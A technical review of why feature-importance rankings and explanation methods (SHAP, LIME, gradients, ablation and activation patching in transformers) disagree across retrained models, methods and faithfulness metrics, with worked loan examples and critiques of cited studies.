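Their main argument is based on symmetry. Suppose two features play exactly the same role in the data, so that swapping them changes nothing. If a model relies more on the first, swapping its two inputs gives an equally accurate model that relies more on the second. A training procedure that treats the features alike is equally likely to produce either model, so each ranking should occur half the time.

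Real features are rarely this symmetrical. For unequal features, Caraker and colleagues approximate the share of trained models that reverse the usual order by

Φ(−Δ/σ)

where Δ is the difference between the features' average scores, σ is the standard deviation of that difference from one trained model to the next, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If Δ is zero, half the models reverse the order. If Δ equals σ, 16% do, and if it is twice σ, about 2% do. Correlation matters because it tends to increase σ, so that chance can reverse larger differences. It isn't strictly necessary, since two independent features with exactly equal effects would also change places at random.

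Correlation between two features is also not enough to make their ranking unstable. The paper reports tests with XGBoost, a widely used library for boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees. In breast cancer data, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped ranks in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in only 2%. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, no correlated pair was unstable, even though borrowers' age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86.

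The models also have to differ, and XGBoost makes random choices only if the analyst has it train each tree on a random subset of the cases or features. Without this, 50 models trained on the same data with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices) were identical. The measured instability also depends on the test data. When each model had its own training and test split, 37% of feature pairs in the breast cancer data were unstable, compared with 23% when all models shared one test set.

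Despite the theorem, an auditor can still describe how one deployed model ranks its features. The model has a definite ranking under a given measure, and that ranking can be faithful and complete. Problems arise when the auditor presents the ranking as a fact about the data or expects it to stay the same after the model is retrained.

### How different must two features be?

If two correlated features have unequal effects, a large enough gap between those effects should make their order stable. Caraker and colleagues report two experiments on how large the gap must be, and the results conflict. One experiment varies both the correlation and the gap between the features' true weights over a grid of settings. The other holds the correlation at 0.9 and varies the gap in finer steps. The flip rate is the share of pairs of trained models that rank the two features in opposite orders.

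| Gap between true weights | Flip rate in the grid, at correlation 0.9 | Flip rate in the sweep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50.5% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 47.9% |
| 0.2 | 48% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 19% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% |

The paper uses both results without reconciling them. It concludes from the grid that one effect must be at least nearly twice as large as the other at this correlation, but from the sweep that weights of 1.1 and 0.9 are far enough apart.

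Both experiments seem to have used 20 models and the same definition of a flip, so these factors probably don't explain why their results differ. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and every percentage in the table matches, after rounding, the share of pairs that disagree when 20 models split into two groups. For example, a split of 7 and 13 gives 48%, 5 and 15 gives 40%, and 2 and 18 gives 19%. Chance is also unlikely to explain the difference. For gaps from 0.2 to 0.7, the grid's percentages imply that 19 of 80 models reversed the order, while none of 80 did in the sweep.

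A further test in the paper, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5, produced no flips even at a correlation of 0.95, where the grid has a flip rate of 27%. The paper does not give the grid's settings, but the grid probably comes from a noisier experiment, perhaps with fewer cases or a new sample of data for each model. If so, both results can be correct, because the flip rate depends on σ as well as on the gap. In that case, an auditor could not use a threshold from either experiment and would have to retrain the model being audited.

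Caraker and colleagues also conclude that conditional SHAP does not solve the problem for features with equal effects. Their experiments do not test this properly, because they used the "interventional" mode of the SHAP software. "Interventional" is Chen and colleagues' term for marginal replacement, and Caraker and colleagues themselves warn that this mode is not truly conditional. Conditional SHAP should at least reduce the disagreement, because it splits the credit evenly between two identical inputs whichever one the model uses, as in the earlier example. With near-duplicates, the order could still change from model to model, but the scores would usually be close.

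### Boosting, lasso and random forests

The size of the disagreement depends on the kind of model. Caraker and colleagues estimate how unequal the scores of two equally useful features become within a single model.

A boosted model adds trees one after another, and each new tree corrects errors that the earlier ones left. Whichever feature the first tree happens to split on takes up most of the signal that the two features share, so later trees have less use for the other. Under the paper's axioms, out of T splits the leading feature gets T/(2 − ρ²) and the other gets (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²). If scores are proportional to splits, the ratio between them is

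1 / (1 − ρ²)

which is 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9 and grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1.

Real boosted models were much less lopsided. At a correlation of 0.9, the ratio of splits was 1.99 for trees with a single split, 1.30 for trees three levels deep and 1.90 for those six levels deep. The researchers therefore corrected the formula to 1/(1 − αρ²), where α is the share of a feature's signal that one tree captures. A single split at the middle of a Gaussian feature captures 2/π (about 64%) of its variance. Using this value for α, the formula fits the simplest trees fairly well, but the ratio can't exceed about 2.75, so it no longer grows dramatically near a correlation of 1.

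The lasso is a linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Caraker and colleagues assume that it keeps one feature from each correlated group and drops the rest, which makes the ratio infinite at any positive correlation. This assumption does not always hold. If two standardised features both have a true weight of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, then with unlimited data and a moderate penalty, the lasso shrinks both weights equally and keeps both features. With limited data, it often drops one of two near-duplicates, and which one can depend on the sample.

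The trees in a random forest learn separately, so no feature gains a lasting advantage by coming first. The paper argues informally that the ratio between the importance scores of two equally useful features approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. Retraining the forest can still change the order of two such features, but their scores would be so similar that few readers who saw them alongside the ranks would be misled.

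The paper covers the lasso and forests only in theory, but it does test neural networks. On the breast cancer data, 87% of feature pairs were unstable across retrained networks, compared with 37% for XGBoost. The networks' SHAP scores were estimated from random samples, so the researchers also scored one fixed network 20 times. Only 11% of pairs were unstable in that test, which means that most of the instability came from differences between the networks rather than from sampling.

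### A survey of 77 datasets

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They computed each feature's mean absolute SHAP value and compared pairs of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. They counted a pair as unstable if more than 10% of the models (at least 3 of the 20) ranked its features in the opposite order from the majority. At least one correlated pair appeared in 71 datasets, and at least one unstable pair in 52 (68% of all 77).

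The survey counted a dataset as unstable if any pair of its features was unstable, even if both ranked near the bottom. It did not measure how often the "most important feature" changed, although the paper's introduction describes the result as that feature changing in 68% of datasets. Datasets with more features have more pairs that could be unstable, which probably explains much of why 93% of datasets with 20 or more features were unstable, compared with 35% of those with fewer.

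Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative figure, since 20 models often fail to reveal a pair whose true reversal rate is just above 10%. But a sample of 20 can also make a stable pair look unstable. If 5% of all possible models reverse a pair, the chance that at least 3 of 20 do so is 7.5%. In a dataset with 30 such pairs, the chance that at least one would be counted as unstable is about 90% if the pairs are independent, although none is truly unstable by the survey's definition. Among eight of the datasets, the share with an unstable pair also varied between 50% and 75%, depending on the number and depth of the trees.

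The survey shows that unstable feature rankings are common in ordinary data. It provides much less evidence on how often retraining would change the top few features, which are the ones most readers of an audit look at.

### Averaging over many models

The paper's remedy is to give up completeness. An analyst trains about 25 models with different seeds, computes each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and averages these values across the models. If two features' averages differ by less than 1.96 standard errors of the difference, the analyst reports a tie. The method, called DASH, leaves the deployed model and its predictions unchanged.

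In one simulation where features within a group had a correlation of 0.9, the flip rate was 18.7% for a single model and 3.7% after averaging over 25 models. Recomputing one model's SHAP values on resampled cases did not help, because the disagreement was between models. Ranking two features only when their confidence intervals did not overlap gave a flip rate of 3.1%, but left almost half the pairs unranked.

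Twenty-five models are not always enough. The paper's summary promises a flip rate below 1%, which comes from one simulation. For the two measures of tumour size, the rate was 45% with single models, still 45% with averages over 10, and 30% with averages over 25. The number needed to keep reversals to 5% is roughly

M = 2.71 σ² / Δ²

If the difference in importance between two features is half its standard deviation across models, 11 models are enough. For the tumour measures, the difference is about 0.15 standard deviations, so the analyst would need about 120 models.

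The paper nevertheless reports no flips for that pair when averaging over 50 models. This is probably an artefact of having only 50 models for the test. If the researchers drew them without replacement, every average included the same 50 models and so produced the same order. By their formula, about 14% of averages over 50 newly trained models would reverse the order.

A tie also needs careful wording, because it may mean that the features are equally important or only that the analyst trained too few models to separate them. With five models, which the paper suggests for a quick check, the second explanation is often more likely.

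Even a precise average describes the training procedure rather than the deployed model, which limits its use in an audit. Suppose that half of the accurate models use income alone and the other half use the neighbourhood alone. The average ranks the two features equally, which is not true of any of the models, including the one the bank deployed. Caraker and colleagues accept this limit and advise anyone debugging a deployed model to report that model's own scores, with a warning that they are unstable. They also apply the theorem to discrimination audits and credit refusals, which raise the same question of whether to explain the model in use or the models that might have replaced it.

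### The same decision for different reasons

A bank may have to choose between different types of model that are about equally accurate, such as a boosted model and a logistic regression. This choice can affect the explanations more than retraining the same type of model with a new seed does.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) trained five kinds of model (three versions of boosting, a random forest and a logistic regression) on 24 datasets. In about 68% of test cases, all five gave the same label, for example "high risk". For each of these cases, the study computed every model's SHAP values and compared the models in pairs, making 93,510 comparisons. It measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two models rank the features in the same order and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

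The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons and below 0.3 in 18%. Even among the top three features, 76.8% of pairs differed on at least one. The average rank correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and a logistic regression.

In census data on income, for example, XGBoost's main features were marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's were education, sex and age. Correlation between features probably explains part of this difference, because a model can infer a person's sex from relationship values such as "husband" and "wife".

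A smaller comparison added neural networks:

| Models compared | Mean rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear and linear | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.51 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.51 | 46.9% |

The feature rankings of two neural networks agreed barely more than those of a network and a tree-based model, so model type cannot fully explain the disagreement. Thackshanaramana acknowledges this and suspects that networks with different random starting points reach different solutions.

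The study's main evidence that model type matters is weaker than it looks. In a controlled test on 20 datasets, pairs of XGBoost models with different seeds had a rank correlation of exactly 1, while XGBoost and logistic regression had 0.37. Thackshanaramana concludes that randomness in training explains none of the gap. But the study used default settings, under which XGBoost does no random sampling, and Caraker and colleagues found that changing the seed has no effect without it. The test therefore probably compared identical XGBoost models.

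The study may not have held the measure fully constant either. It used one algorithm to compute SHAP for trees and another for logistic regression, and the two can fill in missing features differently. When it used LIME for all models on five of the datasets, the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. Thackshanaramana argues that the gap shrank because LIME approximates every model by a linear one, which hides some real differences. Both this and the difference between SHAP algorithms may have contributed, and the experiment cannot separate them.

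Thackshanaramana also offers a theoretical reason for the gap. A linear model cannot represent interactions, such as experience being worth more to people with more education. The marginal SHAP value of education depends only on education in a linear model, but it also depends on experience in a tree-based model that has learned the interaction, and more data would not remove this difference.

For the same reason, the disagreement need not be an error. If one model contains an interaction between features and the other cannot represent one, they are different functions, even if they give many people the same label. For example, both can label an applicant high risk when one estimates the risk of default at 55% and the other at 95%.

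Even identical scores would not be enough. For the earlier applicant who is one standard deviation below average on all three features, the income model and the neighbourhood model both predict 1.6 below average, but marginal SHAP divides this differently:

| Model | Income | Neighbourhood | Years in job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income model | −1 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Neighbourhood model | −0.3 | −0.7 | −0.6 |

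The two rankings are opposites, with a rank correlation of −1, and each is correct for its own model. If the applicant moved to an average neighbourhood and nothing else changed, the neighbourhood model's prediction would rise by 0.7 and the income model's would stay the same. An explanation that made the two models look alike would hide this difference.

Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score for judging whether an explanation depends on the choice of model. The score is the average rank correlation between several models' explanations for the same case. When four models had a score above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the score was below 0.5. The thresholds come from the same datasets as this test, so they may work less well elsewhere. If a bank found a low score for an applicant, another accurate model might have produced different reasons,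 but the score would not show that the deployed model's explanation is wrong.

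## How often explanation methods disagree, and how analysts choose between them

Analysts often run several ready-made tools on a single prediction and compare the explanations. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how much popular tools contradict each other on the same model and asked practitioners what they do when this happens.

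They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies who used explanation methods in their daily work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often run into disagreement. When asked what counts as disagreement, 21 mentioned different top features, 19 opposite signs, 18 a different order among the top features, and 16 a different order for features of particular interest, such as salary and credit score. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. All but one thought that the scores were not comparable, because the methods use different scales.

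### Measuring agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures of agreement. Four of them look only at the k features with the largest absolute scores in each explanation:

Feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

Rank agreement = (number of features in the same position in both lists) / k

Sign agreement counts the shared features whose scores also have the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both the same sign and the same position. The other two measures are rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, which compare the order of any chosen set of features:

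Pairwise rank agreement = (pairs in the same order in both explanations) / (all pairs)

How much two explanations appear to disagree depends heavily on the measure of agreement. Suppose one explanation ranks income, debt, age, savings and rent in that order, and another ranks income last but keeps the other four in the same order. Across all five features, feature agreement is 1, pairwise rank agreement is 0.6, and rank agreement and rank correlation are both 0.

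Chance also produces some agreement. One of the main tests compared the top five of seven features. Two such lists always share at least three features, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6. Two random rankings would average 0.71. Rank agreement between two random rankings averages one divided by the number of features, or 0.14 for seven features and 0.05 for 20.

### Results by dataset

The tests covered six methods. LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values by sampling, query the model with altered inputs. The other four use the gradient, the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature. The plain gradient method reports this slope, and SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the input. Gradient × input multiplies the slope by the feature's value, and integrated gradients adds it up along a path from a baseline to the input.

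Two of the four datasets were tables. COMPAS covers 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features, and the models predicted whether a commercial algorithm had rated each defendant high or low risk. German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features. The researchers trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and a boosted tree model on each dataset. The gradient methods do not work on trees, so the researchers could compare only LIME and KernelSHAP on the random forest and boosted tree models.

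On COMPAS, the plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but the methods in one pair disagreed strongly with those in the other. For the neural network, ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. Disagreement was at least as strong for the neural network as for the logistic regression, and stronger on German Credit than on COMPAS. Part of the difference between the datasets arises because German Credit has 20 features and COMPAS has seven, and exact matches in rank are less likely with more features. Overall disagreement did not change drastically when the researchers added datasets with 54 and 128 features.

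The other two datasets were news sentences, classified by topic with a recurrent neural network, and photographs, classified with the image network ResNet-18. For text, the top-k measures used the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence.

| Data | Methods compared | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | most pairs | rank agreement below 0.1 |
| Text | gradient and gradient × input | feature agreement 0.61 |
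| Text | LIME with other methods | rank correlation 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Text | KernelSHAP with other methods | rank correlation 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Images, scored by region | LIME and KernelSHAP | rank correlation 0.90, feature agreement 0.95 |
| Images, scored by pixel | integrated gradients and SmoothGrad | rank correlation 0.001 |

### How practitioners choose

In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations for the COMPAS neural network to 25 people, 13 from academia and 12 from industry. For each pair of methods, the researchers had picked the defendant for whom the two rankings agreed most. Even so, participants said in 68% of their responses that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

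Participants then had to choose which explanation to rely on. They favoured KernelSHAP, often because they knew it or thought it suited tabular data. Those who chose integrated gradients mostly did so because its paper claimed improvements over earlier methods. Others chose the explanation that matched their intuition, a reason that made up 40% of those given by academics and 26% of those given by people in industry. This is risky for an auditor, because an explanation that reveals an unexpected flaw in the model is likely to look less plausible than one that does not.

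The researchers also asked participants how they resolved disagreements in their own work. Only 14 had met such disagreements. Seven (50%) made an arbitrary choice, such as picking a favourite method, five (36%) did not know or did not resolve them, and two used a measure of how faithful each explanation was to the model. The 86% often quoted from the study combines the first two groups, so it represents 12 people.

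### Are the methods measuring the same thing?

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, reply that many such comparisons are between methods that compute different quantities. They argue that comparing two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share the same baseline, the same way of filling in missing features, and the same path or perturbations. They would find it strange if plain gradients and KernelSHAP agreed. (They also report that the median rank correlation in the study by Krishna and colleagues was below 0.5, but that study gives no such median.)

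The loan example supports their point. One applicant's income is 0.2 standard deviations below average, and their years in the job are 2 below. The gradient gives income 1 and years in the job 0.6, as it does for every applicant. Marginal SHAP and integrated gradients from the average applicant both give −0.2 and −1.2. The signs and the ranking by magnitude are reversed, but both results are correct. The gradient describes the effect of a small change, while the other scores divide up the applicant's shortfall from the average. In a linear model, SmoothGrad equals the gradient, and gradient × input equals integrated gradients from a baseline of zero, so the pattern on COMPAS is roughly what the formulas predict.

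Sarpong and Commey propose four steps for investigating a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output of the model and score the same units, such as words or pixels.
2. Compare how the methods fill in missing features and which baselines they use.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by comparing it with a run that uses more samples or steps.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the methods match on all of these points.

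Two methods can still disagree after these steps without either being wrong, because they may divide an interaction between features by different rules. Suppose the model is x1² × x2, both features equal 1, and the baseline is 0 for both. Shapley values give each feature 1/2, because neither changes the output while the other is 0. Integrated gradients assigns 2/3 to x1 and 1/3 to x2, because the output is twice as sensitive to x1 along the straight path from the baseline to the input. Both calculations are exact and use the same output and baseline.

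The procedure can help an analyst find out why two explanations differ, but not which one to use. The data scientists in the interviews were trying to answer one question with several tools, some of which may have addressed a different question.

Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item checklist for reporting explanations, which they illustrate with a credit model:

| Item | What to report | Credit example |
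| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Model and the output explained | boosted trees, probability of default |
| 2 | What counts as a feature, and how scores are displayed | 14 columns of a table |
| 3 | Baseline or reference cases | 1,000 cases from the training data |
| 4 | How missing features are filled in | marginal replacement |
| 5 | Path or sampling scheme | exact SHAP algorithm for trees |
| 6 | Axioms met and not met | efficiency, symmetry, dummy and others |
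| 7 | Approximation error and random seeds | no sampling error |
| 8 | Whether the scores change when the model or training labels are randomised | scores change almost completely |
| 9 | One test of faithfulness and one of stability | infidelity of 0.012 |
| 10 | Known problems in this setting | income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

Most of this takes a line or two to report, and without items 3 and 4 a reader cannot tell what a SHAP value means. The ninth item is harder to use, because the example omits the stability test that the checklist requires and gives an infidelity score that is difficult to interpret. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change in output predicted from the importance scores and the actual change when the inputs are perturbed. Even a value as small as 0.012 has a square root of 0.11, which would be a large error in a probability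 of default. The checklist also doesn't cover whether the ranking would hold after retraining.

### Faithfulness scores disagree too

Analysts could choose between explanations by testing which is most faithful to the model. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), working at the bank Capital One, compared three such tests in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*. The prediction gap measures how much the model's output changes when noise is added to the k highest-ranked features. Ablation perturbs the features in order of importance and measures how quickly the model's performance falls. Bottleneck distance compares the overall shape of each method's explanations and favours the method whose explanations are most typical.

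The researchers first used a logistic regression on synthetic data and took each feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its value. They then assigned a growing share of these explanations to the wrong cases, which should make measured faithfulness fall steadily. Of the three tests, only ablation showed a steady fall. Bottleneck distance barely changed until half the explanations were misplaced, and the prediction gap did not fall consistently. On the other datasets, the three tests showed little agreement about which explanations were best.

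The settings of a single test can also change which method does best. On a dataset of spam emails, Barr and colleagues used the prediction gap to compare versions of integrated gradients with different baselines. One baseline did best when k was 11 or less, another when k was between 12 and 41, and a third when k was above 41. At the chosen k, random scores did better than one of the real explanations.

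Such conflicts arise partly because each test favours explanations that share its assumptions. For the applicant with slightly low income and very few years in the job, adding the same amount of noise to each feature in turn changes the output most for income, which has the larger weight. Replacing each feature in turn with its average changes the output most for years in the job. The noise test therefore favours the gradient, and the replacement test favours SHAP. This probably also helps explain why the prediction gap failed on the synthetic data, where the noise was the same size for every case but the true contributions depended on each case's values.

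*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes choosing a faithfulness test by its "diagnosticity", the probability that it rates the more faithful of two explanations higher. Measuring diagnosticity requires knowing beforehand which explanation is more faithful. This is easy to establish when one of them is random, but much harder when both come from serious methods.

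The problem also affects explanations written in ordinary prose. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness tests to explanations that language models wrote for questions from the ECQA dataset. The tests gave opposite verdicts in 48% of cases on average, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses. The rate ranged from 36% to 54% across four models.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) analyses eight of these tests and concludes that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. Checking an explanation's accuracy requires knowing what it claims, and a list of important features leaves this unclear. The list could mean that the decision depends on those features or that they are enough to support it. Suppose a model refuses anyone with either a recent bankruptcy or a very low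 income, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the bankruptcy passes a test that keeps the named feature and removes the rest, because the model still refuses, but it fails a test that removes the named feature, because the low income still leads to a refusal.

Shanklin and colleagues therefore advise analysts to choose a test based on what the explanation is for, and to justify that choice. This takes more work than running a standard benchmark, but analysts who just run the benchmark are accepting whatever test it uses.

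### Interactions between features

Methods also disagree because they treat interactions between features differently. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot et al., 2024) compares SHAP, permutation importance and partial dependence, which is the model's average prediction when one feature is fixed at a given value. All three use marginal replacement. The paper divides a prediction into each feature's own effect and the additional effects of features in combination. Partial dependence counts only the feature's own effect. SHAP adds an equal share of each interaction that involves the feature, and permutation importance adds the whole of each interaction.

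Shanklin and colleagues give an example that shows how much this matters. Compared with an approved applicant, a refused one has a short credit history and uses a large share of the available credit. Together these raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. For this applicant, the three rules give:

| Method | Credit history | Credit use | Late payments | Inquiries |
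| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partial dependence | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 |
| SHAP | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Permutation, for one case | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |

A notice listing the top two SHAP reasons would include late payments and inquiries, although correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the risk more. Permutation would identify credit history and credit use here, but it would fail if either problem alone were enough to add the full 4. Correcting just one would then not lower the risk, so permutation would give both 0, while SHAP would give each 2 and partial dependence would give each 4.

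Laberge and colleagues prove that their versions of the three methods agree if the model has no interactions between features. The result does not extend to methods that treat correlation differently. For example, the linear loan model has no interactions, yet drop-and-refit and conditional Shapley values rank its features differently from marginal SHAP.

One remedy for disagreement is to divide the cases into regions where the model has fewer interactions between features and explain each region separately. In a toy example, the output equals x0 when x1 is positive and x2 otherwise. Across all cases, x1 has no importance under partial dependence but as much as x0 and x2 under permutation importance. A decision tree trained to reduce interactions split the cases at x1 = 0.02. On each side of the split, the model uses almost only one feature, and the methods nearly agree.

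The researchers tested this on random forests and boosted trees for six datasets. Smaller regions reduce disagreement partly by making all the scores smaller, so they compared their trees against random splits and against ordinary decision trees fitted to the model's output. The ordinary trees shrank the scores most, but the researchers' trees reduced disagreement more. In a model of hourly bike rentals, permutation ranked the working-day variable second, SHAP ranked it fourth, and partial dependence gave it no importance. Separating working days from other days showed that the measures disagreed because demand peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days.

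With regional explanations, readers have to interpret a separate ranking for each region and check how the regions were drawn. A feature that defines the regions can score zero inside all of them. If a tree split applicants by sex, for example, sex would be constant within each region and would score zero in both rankings, even if the model treated men and women very differently. Laberge and colleagues suggest that analysts who prefer a single overall explanation should report all three methods side by side, so that readers can take disagreement as a sign of interactions.

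### When methods agree

Explanation methods can agree because they share assumptions. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on photographs, where both scored the same image regions. Both methods hide some of the regions, record the model's output and fit a linear model to the results. Their agreement is evidence that the estimates are stable, but it is weak evidence that hiding regions was a good way to study the model.

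*When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (Zhao, Chen and Su, 2026) investigated why teams of language-model agents succeed or fail. The researchers trained two boosted models, XGBoost and LightGBM, to predict from up to 245 features whether a team's answer would be correct. They rescaled each model's feature importances to run from 0 to 1, then averaged the two sets. For teams built on Llama models, the number of tokens (pieces of text) that the underlying model wrote when working alone scored 1.0, so both XGBoost and LightGBM ranked it first, or very nearly. For teams built on Qwen models, the length of the answer scored only 0.58, so XGBoost and LightGBM cannot both have ranked it first.

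The agreement on Llama makes it less likely that the top feature, length, is a quirk of one boosting library, but it doesn't establish that length itself matters. The second feature, at 0.72, was the text's total entropy, which is the model's uncertainty summed over all tokens. Longer texts tend to have higher total entropy, so the two features are likely to be correlated, and both libraries could split importance between them in the same misleading way. Zhao and colleagues ran a separate causal analysis for this reason.

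Developers can also exploit assumptions that explanation methods share. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Dylan Slack and colleagues on LIME and KernelSHAP, which both query a model with unrealistic inputs. A developer can build a model that discriminates against real people but shows no bias on those inputs. Both methods may then make the model look harmless, and an auditor who used one to check the other would be falsely reassured.

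Agreement is more informative when the methods make different assumptions. In the loan example with a correlation of 0.5, all six measures ranked the features in the same order, including those that retrain the model and those that use conditional replacement. An auditor could report that ranking without first deciding which measure was right.

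## Scoring the components inside a neural network

Researchers also score the internal components of a neural network, mostly by ablation, to find out which ones produce a given behaviour. Redundancy between components causes much the same problem as correlation between inputs. If two components can do the same job, removing either one may change very little.

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and updates the list in a series of layers. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, describe this list as a main channel, the "residual stream", which every component reads from and adds its output to. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks, each containing thousands of neurons,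 process one token at a time. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, count 234 components in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model: 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks. The MLP blocks contain 239,616 neurons in total.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components thought to produce a given behaviour. The best-studied circuit is in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. It completes sentences such as "Ann and Bob went out, and Bob gave a drink to" with the right name, "Ann". Researchers usually measure success by the margin, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one.

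### What to put in a component's place

Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so setting an output to zero has the same effect as deleting the component. Setting it to its average replaces the component with a constant, as García-Carrasco and colleagues point out. Resample ablation inserts the component's output on a different input, and optimal ablation inserts the constant that gives the model the lowest loss.

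The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose that a prediction is the sum of several independent components' outputs and has no error. One component is steady, with an average output of 5 and a variance of 1. Another is variable, with an average of 0 and a variance of 4. Ablating each component raises the mean squared error by these amounts:

| Ablation | Steady component | Variable component | What the score measures |
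| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 26 | 4 | everything the component adds |
| Mean | 1 | 4 | what its variation between inputs adds |
| Resample | 2 | 8 | the harm done by another input's information |
| Optimal | 1 | 4 | what no constant can replace |

Only zero ablation ranks the steady component first. In this linear example, the optimal constant is the average, though the two can differ in a real network. Resampling doubles the score for the same reason that shuffling a feature does. A component in a real network may never output zero, so zero ablation can force the rest of the network to extrapolate.

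In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They recommend mean ablation, which leaves intact whatever is the same for all the sentences, for finding only the mechanism that picks the right name. They recommend zero ablation for also including the mechanism by which GPT-2 works out that a name should come next.

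They illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from code, so its workings are fully known. At each position in a text, it outputs the share of earlier characters that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves that information unchanged, so the connection looks useless, whereas zero ablation destroys it and makes the connection look essential. Three automatic circuit-finding methods had seemed to fail on this model because they used or approximated resampling, while the "correct" circuit assumed zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues compared the methods' results with the circuit that resampling implies, all three matched it perfectly.

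### Activation patching and its shortcuts

Activation patching is resample ablation with a matched pair of inputs, a clean one and a corrupted one that calls for a different answer. In "noising", the analyst runs the network on the clean input and inserts one component's output from the corrupted run, which tests whether the network needs that component when everything else is working. In "denoising", the analyst runs the network on the corrupted input and inserts one component's output from the clean run, which tests how much of the right answer that component can restore by itself.

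Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two scores differ by an interaction term:

Noising score = denoising score + interaction

The interaction is the part of a component's effect that depends on whether the rest of the network is processing the clean or the corrupted input. It is small when the two inputs are very similar. On a grammar task in which the inputs differed by a single word, the noising and denoising scores of GPT-2 small's attention heads had a rank correlation of 0.996. On the name task, with three unrelated names in the corrupted sentence, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. Two analysts who both report "activation patching" could therefore publish almost unrelated rankings if one used noising and the other denoising.

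Exact patching takes a separate run of the network for every component, so researchers often estimate the effect from gradients instead. Attribution patching multiplies the change in a component's output by the slope of the result with respect to that output:

Attribution(c) = (corrupted output − clean output) × slope at the clean input

Multiplying the slope by the change in a component's output fails to estimate the effect of patching where the slope is flat. Suppose the result equals a component's output up to a ceiling of 1, and the output is 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers the result from 1 to 0, but the slope at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages the slope over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. With five points, starting from the corrupted end, the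 outputs are 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4. The average slope is 0.4, so the estimate is −1.2, much closer to the true effect of −1. Relevance patching (RelP) uses the same product but changes the rules for computing the slope, for example by treating the attention pattern as a constant.

### When a backup takes over

A small example with three heads shows how redundancy affects these scores. The primary head adds 2 to the margin for the right name. The backup head adds nothing while the primary is working, but adds 2 if the primary's output is missing. The third head always adds 0.5. The intact network therefore has a margin of 2.5.

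| Score | Primary | Backup | Third head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct effect in the intact network | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ablating it alone | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ablating it once the primary is gone | – | 2 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Ablating the primary and the backup together lowers the margin by 2, although their separate scores add up to 0. An analyst who ablated one head at a time would conclude that only the third head matters. The primary and the backup each get a Shapley value of 1, because whichever is added first raises the margin by 2, the other adds nothing, and each comes first in half of the orderings. These values show that both heads matter, but not that one of them is idle in normal use.

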